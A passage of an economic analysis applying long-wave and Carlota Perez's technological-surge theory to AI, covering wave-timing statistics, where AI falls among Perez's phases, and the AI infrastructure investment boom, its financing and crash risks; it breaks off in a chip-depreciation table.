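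That makes the 61-year cycle the best statistical evidence for a long wave in innovation, but the analysis has problems. The regression assumes that the counts are not overdispersed, but Silverberg and Verspagen found that they are, so even the corrected p-value is too low. The regression also uses a simpler trend than the curved one they preferred, and the long cycle could partly reflect that difference. The longest cycle tested was 66 years, although 213 years of data could contain a longer one.

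The relation between innovation and the economy is also unstable in these results. Before 1850, the low points of innovation roughly matched the low points of Kondratiev's wave. From 1883 to 1970, the high points of innovation matched them instead. de Groot and Franses call this reversal surprising and say they can't tell which pattern will prevail. So even a forecaster who knew exactly where the economy stood in its wave would not know whether to expect many innovations or few. If the 61-year cycle continues past 1976, it peaks in 2002 and reaches its next trough in 2032, which would make the years of rapid progress in AI a bad time for basic innovations in general.

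In the chapter *Who was right?*, Kleinknecht and van der Panne (2006) analysed several authors' series of major innovations and concluded that Schumpeter's cluster hypothesis deserves rehabilitation. They and Silverberg may disagree less than it appears. Both sides accept that major innovations arrive unevenly, which is what Kuznets had asked Schumpeter to show. They still dispute whether there is any regular pattern behind the unevenness, which is the question that matters for forecasting AI's timing.

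### When the next surge would be due

In her version of the theory, Perez dates the starts of five surges to 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971, from the water-powered cotton mill to the microprocessor. The gaps between them are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. Their mean is exactly 50, which matches the "half a century" figure, and their standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) is about 13.

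To forecast the next gap, suppose that the gaps are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The range that should contain the next gap 95% of the time is

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of gaps observed. The multiplier *t* would be 1.96 if the true spread were known, but it rises to 3.18 when one has to estimate the spread from four gaps. The term 1/*n* allows for the fact that the mean is an estimate too. The result is 50 ± 3.18 × 13.4 × 1.12, or roughly 2 to 98 years. Counted from 1971, the next surge should begin somewhere between 1973 and 2069.

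The width of this range does not depend much on the details:

| Assumption | 95% range for the next gap | Start of the next surge |
|---|---|---|
| Perez's dates, normal distribution | 2 to 98 years | 1973 to 2069 |
| Perez's dates, normal distribution for the logarithm of the gap | 17 to 136 years | 1988 to 2107 |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's dates, normal distribution | 1 to 104 years | 1981 to 2084 |
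| Perez's dates, mean and spread known exactly | 24 to 76 years | 1995 to 2047 |

The second row uses logarithms because the normal distribution allows negative gaps, which are impossible. The last row shows that even with thousands of years of data, the range would still be about fifty years wide if the gaps kept varying as much as they have so far.

If no new surge has begun by 2026, the assumptions in the first row give about an even chance that one will begin within ten years and a one-in-forty chance that it will begin after 2090, which is too wide a range for a government to plan much around.

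If surges began at random, with the same probability each year, four gaps as similar as those between Perez's surges would occur only about one time in fifty. But historians use judgement to choose these dates. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, for example, start the fourth revolution in 1930, 22 years later than Perez does. Anyone who expects a surge every half-century may unintentionally prefer events that are about that far apart.

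Wave timing alone is therefore almost useless for forecasting when AI will transform the economy. The record is equally consistent with a surge beginning in 1995, 2022 or 2060. The gap between the start of one surge and the next is also different from the time a technology takes to spread, though both are often said to be about fifty years. New surges could begin every fifty years and each take ten years to reach most sectors, or begin every ten years and each take fifty, with several under way at once.

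### The reply from mechanism

Perez and Freeman would not accept this as a refutation, because their argument never depended on a regular period. According to Silverberg, Freeman and Louçã considered the statistical evidence for long waves unsatisfactory and did not rely on it. They argue that the same process recurs: a cluster of related technologies emerges, fits badly with existing institutions, laws and labour relations, and brings its full benefits only after those have changed. The length of this process can vary from one century to another. Some other long-wave scholars would go further. *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* suggests that economics would gain from accepting that technology develops unevenly, even if that meant giving up the long wave as a concept.

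This reply is reasonable, but it limits what the theory can predict. The political scientists Nathaniel Beck and Joshua Goldstein had a similar debate about cycles of war. Goldstein argued that a cycle need not keep to calendar time. Silverberg answers that almost any random process would then count as a cycle, unless someone can specify how the cycle's own time relates to the calendar. A theory of recurring phases without fixed lengths can help us organise history, and perhaps even identify the present phase, but it can't help us predict how many years of that phase are left.

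A mechanism can still be informative about speed if it explains why long waves last decades. Silverberg and Doris Lehnert built a model in which innovations arrive at random. Each innovation requires new equipment, and firms invest more in the types of equipment that earn higher profits, so better technologies gradually displace worse ones. The simulated economy still goes through long swings, many of them lasting 40 to 60 years. If an economist dated long waves from the simulated output, innovation would appear to rise and fall with them, and depressions would even seem to trigger it. Mensch's pattern could therefore appear even if his explanation were false.

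The model also suggests an explanation for the timing, which Rosenberg and Frischtak had asked for. In simulations of a closely related model, the economist Reiner Franke found that the length of the swings depends on how long the equipment for each innovation stays in use. Studies of canals, railways, roads and energy systems, which Silverberg summarises, offer some support. Many of these systems took about fifty years to spread and followed one another at similar intervals, though Silverberg calls it a mystery why they keep to fifty years. Other technologies spread much faster and at less regular intervals. *Long Waves, Technology Diffusion, and Substitution*, from the research institute where much of this work took place, also describes the clusters as not sharply separated or very rigid.

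If long waves lasted half a century because equipment was replaced slowly, AI would spread at that pace only to the extent that it also needs new power grids, factories and other long-lived capital. Where AI runs on computers and networks that businesses already own, slow replacement would not delay it by decades, and any delay would need another cause, such as the institutions that Perez emphasises.

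## Perez's phases and where AI falls in them

Perez blames the slow pace of past revolutions on people more than on equipment. Each revolution changes what counts as good practice in every industry, and firms that did well under the old practice are slow to give it up. Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, traces capitalism's half-century swings to this resistance. Many writers now apply her scheme to AI, but they disagree about whether AI comes at the start, middle or end of a revolution.

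### How a surge unfolds

A surge begins when an input becomes cheap enough to use almost everywhere. The input is often a source of energy, such as oil, and sometimes a material or component, such as steel or the microchip. Entrepreneurs build new products and industries around it, and new infrastructure makes transport or communication faster and much cheaper. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) stresses that a revolution is a cluster of innovations that reinforce one another, and that no single technology can produce a long upswing.

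The new industries are a small part of the economy at first. The revolution reaches the rest through what Perez calls a techno-economic paradigm, the shared set of cheap inputs, infrastructure and organising habits that becomes normal practice. A furniture maker, for example, can gain from computers, but only if it changes how it designs its products and manages its stock.

The first half of a surge, installation, usually lasts two or three decades. Financiers lead it by backing entrepreneurs who experiment widely with the new technology, which forces older firms to modernise or close. Perez splits this half into irruption, when the technology first appears, and frenzy, when speculation takes over and investors overbuild the infrastructure. Some regions boom while others decline, and incomes become more unequal.

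A crash then begins the turning point, a period of recession and political conflict that has lasted anywhere from two to 17 years, according to strategy+business' *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age*. It ends when governments have restrained finance and widened the market for the new goods. Deployment, which Perez calls a golden age, follows and lasts another two or three decades. Producing firms now lead, mostly by reinvesting their profits, and the gains reach most sectors and many more people.

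Eventually a revolution reaches the maturity phase, when markets fill up and improvements become harder to make. In Lebdioui (2025), *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, Perez explains that the industries of a revolution mature at roughly the same time, so profits come under pressure across the economy and the search for radically new technologies intensifies. This is her answer to Rosenberg and Frischtak's demand that a theory of long waves show that the end of one wave helps cause the next.

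The table uses Perez's dates. The key inputs are those that Burnett, in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, gives for each surge, slightly simplified.

| Start | Key input | Leading industries | New infrastructure | Turning point | Years from start to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Cotton, water power | Textiles, wrought iron, machinery | Canals, turnpike roads | 1793–97 | 26 |
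| 1829 | Coal | Steam engines, iron, rolling stock | Railways, ports, postal service | 1848–50 | 21 |
| 1875 | Steel | Heavy chemistry, civil and electrical engineering | Steamship routes, transcontinental railways, telegraph | 1890–95 | 20 |
| 1908 | Oil | Cars, petrochemicals, home appliances | Highways, electricity networks | 1929–43 (to 1933 in Europe) | 35 (25 in Europe) |
| 1971 | Microelectronics | Computers, software, telecommunications | Digital networks, the internet | From 2007 | 55 so far |

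The last column matters most for speed. In the four completed surges, broad deployment began 20 to 35 years after the start.

### Mass production, from the Model T to the oil shock

Ford's Model T, launched in 1908, marks the start of the fourth surge, and the company's moving assembly line followed in 1913. Cheap oil was the key input. The new common sense was to make standard goods in huge volumes and sell them at prices ordinary households could afford.

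By the 1920s the surge had reached its frenzy phase. Americans were buying cars in large numbers, and investors poured money into housing, radio, aviation and electricity. The richest tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income just before the crash of 1929. The turning point lasted until 1933 in Europe and 1943 in the United States, making it the longest of the first four turning points. Perez attributes its length partly to resistance to Roosevelt's New Deal, and thinks Americans accepted a larger role for government only after business and the state had worked together during the Second World War.

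Technology kept advancing during the slump. In the 1930s, manufacturers learned to make polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber on a large scale, but the economy lacked customers. After the war, strong unions, the welfare state and wider home ownership gave workers the income to buy what the factories could make. Suburbs created demand for cars and appliances, while Cold War spending funded much of the research that later led to information technology. The share of income going to the top tenth fell to about a third in the 1950s and 1960s.

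Maturity came around 1970. Perez was living in Venezuela, and in the mid-1970s she joined a research team studying why the price of oil had jumped from about $2 to $7.50 a barrel. She told Lebdioui that every product she looked at used oil or electricity, or contained a petrochemical, so higher oil prices were bound to hurt the whole economy. She also noticed that microelectronics were getting cheaper, and concluded that they would replace oil as the driver of innovation.

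Cars had spread widely in the United States before 1929, but the broad boom did not start until 1943 or later. Depression, war and politics account for much of the gap, so the 35 years in the table are a weaker measure of how hard mass production was to adopt than they seem. A technology's requirements do not determine which institutions a country adopts, or when. Perez notes that mass production supported democracies, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

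### Perez's case that AI is a late arrival

Perez counts AI as part of the revolution in information and communications technology (ICT) that began in 1971. Her 2024 essay distinguishes a revolutionary technology, which can transform or destroy many industries, from a technological revolution, which is a cluster of such technologies. She thinks AI is almost certainly a revolutionary technology, but one that belongs to the ICT cluster because it depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, and all three mechanise mental work. In her account, the microprocessor gave ICT its first leap and the internet its second, and AI "may plausibly" become a third.

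Perez's favourite parallel for AI is plastics. They arrived about halfway through the mass-production surge, had almost unlimited uses, and soon entered every industry from textiles to construction. They made skills obsolete and hurt countries that exported natural materials. Perez still classes them as one branch of mass production. She likewise classes electricity as a branch of the age of steel, because generators and long-distance cables both required cheap steel.

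Perez has kept this position and become slightly firmer about it. In 2025 she described AI to Lebdioui as the "latest addition" to information technology. As of December 2026, her website's *Research Project* page lists AI as the third boost to the ICT revolution, starting in the 2020s, whereas she had earlier treated this third leap only as a possibility.

AI's dependence on microchips seems a weak argument against its being the start of a new revolution, because every revolution has depended on the one before. Bessemer steel, one of Perez's own examples, appeared in the middle of the railway age and then became the key input of the next surge. The technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger points out that electric motors prepared the way for the assembly line, but Perez does not class mass production as a late branch of the age of steel.

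Perez partly allows for this. She says a technology that arrives late in a revolution can either become part of it, as plastics did, or be a forerunner of the next, as steel, electricity and the computers of the 1950s were. She adds that AI could lay the groundwork for a sixth revolution based on biotechnology, nanotechnology or other fields.

### Has the ICT revolution already had its golden age?

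Perez's placement also requires the ICT surge to be unfinished, which is getting harder to defend. In 2012 she wrote that the pendulum was "ready to swing back" towards deployment after the crashes of 2001 and 2007–08. Wladawsky-Berger, who met Perez in 2005, has asked her from time to time when deployment would begin, and she has always answered that the necessary financial correction had not yet happened. A turning point that began in 2007 has now lasted 19 years, longer than any before it.

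Perez told Lebdioui that both the installation period and the turning point had lasted longer than any before them, and the *Research Project* page lists the delay as a question for her next book. A 2022 piece listed under *Articles and Blogs* on her website gives six reasons for the delay, three from the nature of ICT and three from its circumstances. The most important are China and a financial sector cut off from production.

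Perez argues that ICT's golden age has not arrived because cheap manufacturing in China prolonged the age of mass production and speculation drew money away from useful investment. Robinson and Schwartz reject this explanation in *Will AI Generate a New Schumpeterian Growth Wave?* (American Affairs, 2024). They say American banks have earned lower returns since the financial crisis than they did between 1984 and 2008, which would be odd if finance were crowding out production. They also see Chinese factories as part of the ICT economy, in which a company such as Apple owns the designs and leaves the manufacturing to others. Workers in this system, unlike those under Fordism, were not paid enough to buy what they made. In Robinson and Schwartz's view, ICT has completed its cycle, and the golden age is missing only because workers in rich countries got little of the gain.

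Others had reached a similar view earlier. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes an argument that deployment was visible in Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook because they grew by reinvesting their own profits, as Perez says producing firms do in that phase. The newsletter Just Two Things (2022) says the ICT surge fits her model well and suggests that she has misread her own theory.

This alternative seems more natural than a turning point with no end, but it means giving up the idea that deployment brings broadly shared prosperity, the part of the theory Perez cares about most.

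### An ending or a beginning

If ICT's deployment period is over, AI could be its last major product. The investor Jerry Neumann compares AI with the shipping container, which on this view completed the age of mass production. In Colossus, he argues that containers created much value but spread it so thinly that hardly any founder or investor got rich, and that investors should assume the same about AI. A blog post summarised in daily.dev's *AI could be the end of the digital wave* (2026) compares AI with lean production, which made factories more efficient without replacing mass production. The post's evidence is that funding for start-ups collapsed in 2022, that AI's breakthroughs came from well-funded companies, and that digital platforms had already saturated most of the sectors they could reach.

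These signs are not very convincing. OpenAI was a start-up when it released ChatGPT in 2022, even though it relied on a large company's money. And one would expect the old markets to be saturated just before a new surge, so saturation doesn't show whether AI belongs to the end of the old surge or the start of a new one.

Robinson and Schwartz argue that the ICT wave is saturated and that AI belongs to the start of the next one. Smartphone sales peaked in 2018, the cost of a transistor stopped falling steadily after 2014, and a new chip factory cost about $18 billion in 2023. Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft announced share buybacks worth $191 billion in the year to June 2024, which suggests they had few better uses for the money. Robinson and Schwartz think the next wave will very likely combine AI with new biotechnology, new materials and renewable energy. They also consider that Perez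 could be right that ICT has further to run, or that shortages, conflict between the United States and China, and resistance from threatened industries could produce a decade of crisis before any new wave takes hold.

The buyback figure is already out of date. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were on course to spend $750 billion on data centres in 2025 and 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). Companies that had too little to invest in are now investing in AI infrastructure, which fits both a new wave and Perez's third leap.

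Perez's possible sixth revolution combines AI with biotechnology and new materials, nearly the same cluster as in Robinson and Schwartz's new wave. The two sides mainly disagree about whether this wave has begun. Other writers count the waves differently without testing their counts. *AI and the Economy* (2026), for example, shows creative destruction as six waves, with AI as the last.

### Patents and market power

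In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?*, Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues studied AI patents filed worldwide between 2000 and 2016 and the organisations that applied for them. Patenting accelerated and spread from the core ICT industries to services outside ICT. It also became less concentrated, as new, young and small applicants changed the ranking of innovators. AI patents led to further inventions. Earlier paradigms also had these features when they emerged, so Damioli and colleagues conclude that AI may bring about a paradigm shift.

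These results show that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology, but they are weak evidence on Perez's question. Plastics would probably have passed the same tests in the 1930s, since they spread to every industry and led to many other inventions. A patent also shows where people expect to use a technology, and they may never use it there. The data end a year before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

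Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, a working paper from the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, argues nearly the opposite, that the paradigm is still the semiconductor one of the 1970s. In this account AI is the paradigm's third "regime", or pattern of innovation and competition, after the internet and the digital platforms. The AI regime is distinguished by its need for computing power on a huge scale, which favours the few companies that can pay for it. AI has reordered the leading companies more than it has displaced them. Of the five giants Moggi lists for 2015, only Meta is missing from the 2025 list, replaced by the chip designer NVIDIA.

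The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Damioli and colleagues count patents from before the race to build very large models. Moggi mostly describes the companies that build those models or supply their chips and data centres, and accepts that the market for applications remains open to many firms. The survival of incumbents is also imperfect evidence that AI belongs to the old paradigm because, as Schumpeter noted, a large company can own both the old method and the new one.

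Moggi also uses "paradigm" for the move from hand-written rules to machine learning within AI research. AI can therefore be a new paradigm in how machines acquire knowledge while being part of an old one in the economy. Some of the dispute about AI's place probably arises because some people have AI research in mind and others the economy.

### What each placement implies for speed

A technology that arrives late can spread quickly because it can use what earlier technologies put in place. The investor Ruchir Sharma contrasts AI with earlier technologies in an essay that the Chinese news site Huxiu published as *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* ("Who will burst the AI bubble?", 2026). Steam power and electricity needed decades of work on railways, roads and grids to reach their potential, and the commercial computers of the 1950s had little visible effect on growth until the internet connected them. AI, by contrast,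 appeared on screens around the world almost overnight. The Irish Times reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users less than three years after its launch.

Makrehchi shows the same pattern within ICT, where personal computers, the internet, smartphones and AI each reached users faster than the one before. Each product could use what its predecessors had built. In Perez's scheme all four belong to a single surge, so the acceleration doesn't necessarily mean that revolutions are getting faster.

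A new revolution would be much slower. If a sixth surge began with ChatGPT in 2022 and took as long to reach deployment as the four completed surges did, broad gains would begin between 2042 and 2057 and take another two or three decades to spread fully. If it began in 2012, near the start of the deep learning boom, broad gains would begin between 2032 and 2047. These ranges are based on only four past surges, too few for a precise forecast.

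| Placement of AI | Who proposes it | What should come next | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the ICT surge | Perez | A crash and reform, then deployment | Fast use; broad gains wait for politics, then take 20 to 30 years |
| End of the ICT surge | Neumann | Wide adoption with thinly spread profits, then a different revolution | Fast, but with a smaller total effect |
| Start of a new surge | Robinson and Schwartz | Heavy investment and conflict over institutions, then deployment | Broad gains from the 2030s to the 2050s |

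Perez's examples show that a technology arriving late in a surge does not always spread quickly. Plastics could use existing factories, chemical plants and shops. Electricity needed power stations, cables and redesigned factories, so its largest gains in manufacturing came decades later, in the following surge. AI is like plastics when an office worker opens a chatbot in a browser, but more like electricity when a hospital has to reorganise its records and staff to use it, or a data centre has to wait for a grid connection.

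Sharma expects AI's effect on productivity to take perhaps decades to appear, even though AI itself arrived on screens overnight. Moggi also expects capability to grow rapidly at the frontier and adoption to be slower elsewhere. Adoption would be slower because most firms rent their AI from a few suppliers and have to fit it into their own work.

To transform society suddenly, AI would have to spread as quickly as a technology that arrives late in a wave and change as much as a full revolution does. Nothing in Perez's history has done both. Plastics spread quickly but changed less than mass production as a whole did, and the five revolutions took decades. AI could still do both in principle, because the infrastructure that lets it spread quickly does not limit how much work it can do.

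### Evidence that could decide between them

Perez told Lebdioui that three features make a set of technologies a revolution: they can raise productivity and cut costs across the economy, the skills and knowledge they require overlap strongly, and they come with a new infrastructure that widens markets. She used these features to explain why green technologies are not a revolution. Expertise in solar power, for example, does not make anyone an expert in wind. The same three features can serve as tests for AI.

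The productivity test can't distinguish a new revolution from a late arrival, because plastics and electricity would both pass it. The test of overlapping knowledge is more useful. AI currently overlaps most with software and microelectronics, which supports Perez's view. If drug discovery and materials science came to depend on the same models, data and skills as AI, a distinct new cluster would be forming. Robinson and Schwartz point to early signs of this, such as Google's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules.

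The evidence from infrastructure is mixed. The data centres are new and enormous, but their output reaches customers over the existing internet. Canals and railways let sellers reach new markets, which data centres have not done so far. A network through which AI systems could find, hire and pay one another might do so.

The key input may be the best evidence for a new surge. Burnett treats AI as a sixth surge with cheap intelligence as its key input, as oil and microchips were in earlier surges. Machine intelligence seems to have a price trend of its own, as oil did, although one could object that it is only computation and so part of the microchip surge. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis reported a thousandfold fall in the price of AI performance, which came when transistors were no longer getting steadily cheaper. Better chip designs explain some of that fall, but better models and competition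 must explain much of it. The case for a new surge would weaken if AI prices stopped falling whenever progress in chips slowed.

A crash in AI shares would do very little to show where AI falls in Perez's phases. It would fit the turning point she expects, since she told The Irish Times, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash", but it would fit the frenzy of a new surge equally well. Crashes also follow booms in technologies that started no revolution. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four booms that needed a physical build-out ended in a bust, including the British bicycle boom of the 1890s.

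### A scheme that bends

Perez's scheme can fit almost any outcome. A rapid spread of AI can be explained by its late arrival, with its infrastructure already in place, and a slow one by its still being installed. Broad prosperity would count as a golden age, and its absence as a failure by governments to bring one about. The definition of a turning point has also loosened. In 2012 Perez described it as an interval of recession, but in the Lebdioui interview it can also be a time of slow and uneven growth, a description that fits most of the years since 2010.

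Perez's scheme still has some use, because it directs attention to things that forecasts based on AI's capabilities can miss, such as who can afford the new products and which firms have reasons to resist them. But it can't set a minimum time for an AI transition if people choose the phase after seeing how fast events moved. To use it that way, they would have to say in advance when AI's surge began, which phase it is in, and how long that phase can last.

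If AI brought large gains to most sectors within a few years, without a crash or major institutional reform beforehand, that would contradict Perez's central claim that economies need decades to absorb a technological revolution.

Perez attributes the delay in earlier surges to people having to learn new methods and unlearn old ones. An AI transition could be faster if this mechanism does not apply. An AI system that takes over a whole job removes the need for some of that learning, and a new firm built around such systems has no old habits to break. New firms such as Ford had the same advantage in earlier surges, but the wider economy still took decades to change because customers, suppliers and governments had to adapt too. AI could escape this pattern only if it sped up their adjustment or made it unnecessary.

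## Investment booms and crashes

In Perez's scheme, a financial crash comes between the building of a new infrastructure and its broad use. The historical record mostly supports the claim that investment booms in new technology tend to end in crashes. The claim that the wider economy can benefit only after the crash is weaker, because people made heavy use of railways and the internet while investors were still losing money on them.

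### How losses can leave something useful

Infrastructure takes years to build and earns little until it is finished, so investors have to guess future demand. If several companies each build enough for most of the expected traffic, together they end up with far more capacity than customers need. They have already spent the money, so each gains by selling at any price above its running costs. Prices collapse, and the companies with the most debt go bankrupt.

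Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 5% to lay a cable. It needs $5 million a year after running costs to pay the interest, but competition pushes prices down and leaves it with only $2 million. If the cable is then sold for $40 million, the lenders lose $60 million, but the buyer can earn a 5% return while still charging customers the lower price.

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model overbuilding mathematically. Investment rises with sales, supply follows investment, and the new supply uses up the demand that attracted the investment. If investment is too high, all three swing up and down, and in a network of related technologies the swings can become chaotic. Roman and Bertolotti think this could bring another "AI winter", a period when interest in AI and funding for it collapse. But demand in their model runs out and recovers later, which seems a poor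 description of demand for a service that businesses use every day.

### Railways and telecoms

In 1846, at the height of Britain's railway mania, Parliament passed 263 Acts authorising about 9,500 miles of new railway. Spending on construction peaked the following year at around 7% of national income. By 1850, railway shares had lost more than half of their 1845 value, and companies never built about a third of the railways that Parliament had authorised. Still, the mania left Britain with roughly 6,000 miles of line, more than half the length of its present network.

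The order of events does not fit Perez's sequence very well, because construction, the crash and the use of the lines all overlapped. Share prices peaked two years before construction did, because shareholders had paid only a deposit and owed the rest in instalments. Passengers used each line as it opened, and the number of journeys more than doubled between 1844 and 1850.

American telecoms companies relied more on debt. Their capital spending (spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets) peaked near $120 billion in 2000. Their share of new high-yield bonds, which are loans to riskier companies, rose from about 15% in 1997 towards half in 2000. Telecoms firms owed about $1 trillion by the time of the crash, and 23 of them went bankrupt, including WorldCom in 2002. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by nearly 77% between March 2000 and September 2002, a loss of $4.4 trillion.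 According to the *Introduction for Bubbles and Crashes*, the index did not regain its inflation-adjusted peak until January 2018.

Shareholders therefore waited almost eighteen years, but the number of people online kept rising through the crash. Kshirsagar points out in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that much of the fibre-optic cable companies laid in the 1990s is still in use. He finds the same pattern of private loss and public gain in American railways after the panic of 1873, and in electricity after Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932.

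Kshirsagar argues that the owners of railways and utilities could not keep most of the gains. Railways charged by weight and distance, and utilities by the kilowatt-hour, so a farmer or factory that used the service well kept the extra profit. The owners also knew little about their customers' businesses and could not easily enter them. Regulation helped, though the first railway law, which Congress passed in 1887, took nearly two decades to have much effect. Access can still be expensive after a crash if the surviving companies are free to charge what they like.

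### How often booms end in busts

Warren and Gildea summarise *Borrowed Time*, William Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Gildea counted some 200 build-out booms, three in four of which ended in a bust. At most about a fifth of the technologies therefore went through both a build-out boom and a bust. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

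The three-in-four figure may be too high, because historians are more likely to notice booms that crashed than build-outs that went smoothly. To address this, Goldfarb and Kirsch compare 88 major technologies, with and without bubbles, in *Bubbles and Crashes*. They find that four things affect whether a bubble forms: how uncertain the technology's prospects are, whether novice investors are paying attention, whether people can buy shares in companies that specialise in the technology, and whether the technology makes a good story. AI seems to score highly on all four.

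A crash in share prices is, by itself, a poor guide to whether use of a technology will grow or shrink. After the British bicycle boom of the 1890s went bust, bicycles became cheaper and many more people bought them. The bust that followed the American nuclear boom of the 1970s held back the technology, and utilities went about three decades without ordering a new reactor that they later completed.

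### The AI boom in late 2026

The largest spenders on AI are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud computing networks. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that the combined capital spending of the five biggest (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to surpass their combined operating cash flow. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* gives a forecast of $1.09 trillion for 2027, about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States.

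Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the American build-out will cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. As a share of the economy, that is more than any of the earlier American booms for which Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives figures:

| Build-out in the United States | Period | Average yearly investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
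| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

Most of the AI spending in the table has yet to happen. The research group Epoch AI put American investment in AI data centres at about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026, on a narrower measure. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 at about $41 billion per gigawatt, or $7.5 trillion in total. The remaining $2.8 trillion or so would go to projects that finish later, and companies could cancel many of those if optimism about AI faded.

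Borrowing is growing along with spending. Meta, for example, sold 80% of its Hyperion data centre, a project of around $30 billion. In such deals, outside investors own the building and the technology company rents it. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites a Morgan Stanley projection that debt will supply about 40% of the money for AI infrastructure. Technology companies mostly pay for the chips themselves, but outside lenders finance the buildings and power supply, where debt often covers 70% to 80% of the cost. If debt covers 80% of a building's cost, a 20% fall in its value wipes out the owners' stake. Regulators could easily underestimate this debt because it doesn't appear in full on the technology companies' accounts.

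In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, the investor Kedrosky (2026) says most Western bubbles have involved one or more of four forces: government, technology, property and credit. He thinks AI is unusual in combining all four, and that perhaps only the railways compare.

The best evidence against an imminent bust is that customers are already paying. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, whereas past busts came after companies had built ahead of paying customers. However, they warn that revenue must grow by 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its current level, to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. If "cover" means breaking even, the yearly cost would be nearly four times what it is today.

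*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) treats AI spending as evidence of what companies expect. The five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment, so they must be counting on an enormous rise in productivity. Telecoms executives were equally willing to risk their companies in 1999, so the firms' confidence doesn't show that they are right. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual sequence for general-purpose technologies, in which investment comes before any measurable gain in national productivity. The AI investment could therefore look bad for a while even if it is sound.

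According to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026), Taiwan's main share index had its largest ever fall in points amid uncertainty about American data-centre policy after the midterm elections. Record falls in points are more likely when an index is high, so this is weak evidence of a turn in the market.

### A boom that has to last long enough

An overvalued market can do lasting good if it funds enough building before prices fall. Caballero (2026) models how this could happen in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*. AI capital, such as a data centre running trained models, does tasks that workers used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. The owners save more as they get richer, which lowers the interest rate and makes a larger stock of capital worth keeping.

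The economy can rest only where the yearly payout on a unit of capital equals the cost of holding it:

*d*(*K*) = *q* [*δ* + *ρ* / (1 + *θqK*)]

*K* is the amount of capital, and *d*(*K*) is its payout. *q* is the price at which investment just replaces the capital that wears out, and *δ* is the fraction that wears out each year. *ρ* is the return owners would require if they had almost no wealth, and *θ* measures how strongly wealth makes them save. The cost on the right falls as *K* grows. The payout on the left falls at first, stays flat while firms deploy AI, and falls again once AI runs into limits such as power or data.

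With enough room to deploy AI, the two sides are equal at three levels of capital. The economy can settle at the lowest or the highest level, and the middle one is a threshold between them. Investors with accurate expectations never take the economy from the low level to the high one, because the prices that would justify building so much capital make sense only after much of it exists.

Over-optimistic investors can push capital to the threshold. If they expect an extra return of *x* a year that AI will not deliver, they bid up the price of capital, which encourages building. Disappointing results lower the extra return they expect from its starting value *x*₀ to *x*₀/(1 + *ht*) after *t* years, where *h* is the initial speed of learning. The expected extra return needed to sustain the boom also shrinks as capital accumulates, and it reaches zero at the threshold. The boom succeeds if capital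 reaches the threshold before the extra return investors expect falls below the level needed.

Suppose investors start by expecting an extra 6 percentage points a year, and the boom needs 4 points when firms begin to deploy AI. If *h* is 0.25, the belief halves to 3 points in four years, so by then capital must have covered at least a quarter of the distance to the threshold. If *h* is 1, the belief halves in one year, so capital must cover that distance within the year.

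Share prices fall whether the boom succeeds or fails. After a successful boom, the capital remains and the economy keeps growing towards the high level. After a failed one, owners let the extra capital wear out until the economy is back where it started. A failed boom therefore ends more harshly than in the railway story, where even a badly timed crash leaves something valuable behind.

Caballero's numbers are illustrative, so we can't use them to work out how near the threshold is, or whether one exists. The model also leaves out debt, bank failures and unemployment, which cause much of the harm in real crashes. In the model, the threshold is higher when *δ* is higher, so a boom in equipment that wears out quickly has to go further before it can sustain itself. This probably holds more widely.

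### Chips age faster than railways

Railway tracks that American companies laid in the 1880s were still worth using in the 1920s. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, because newer chips overtake them and heavy use wears them out. His earlier post, *Lifespan of AI Chips* (Princeton CITP), contrasts this with the five or six years over which companies spread the chips' cost in their accounts. In early 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some servers and network equipment from six years to five, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

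Chips and other computing equipment make up about $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion cost of a typical 200-megawatt AI campus. The table shows how much of the original investment would remain if each asset lost value in a straight line over its life, assumed to be forty years for buildings, power equipment and railways.

| Years after opening | AI campus, chips last 3 years | AI campus, chips last 6 years | Railway |
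|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 76% | 95% |
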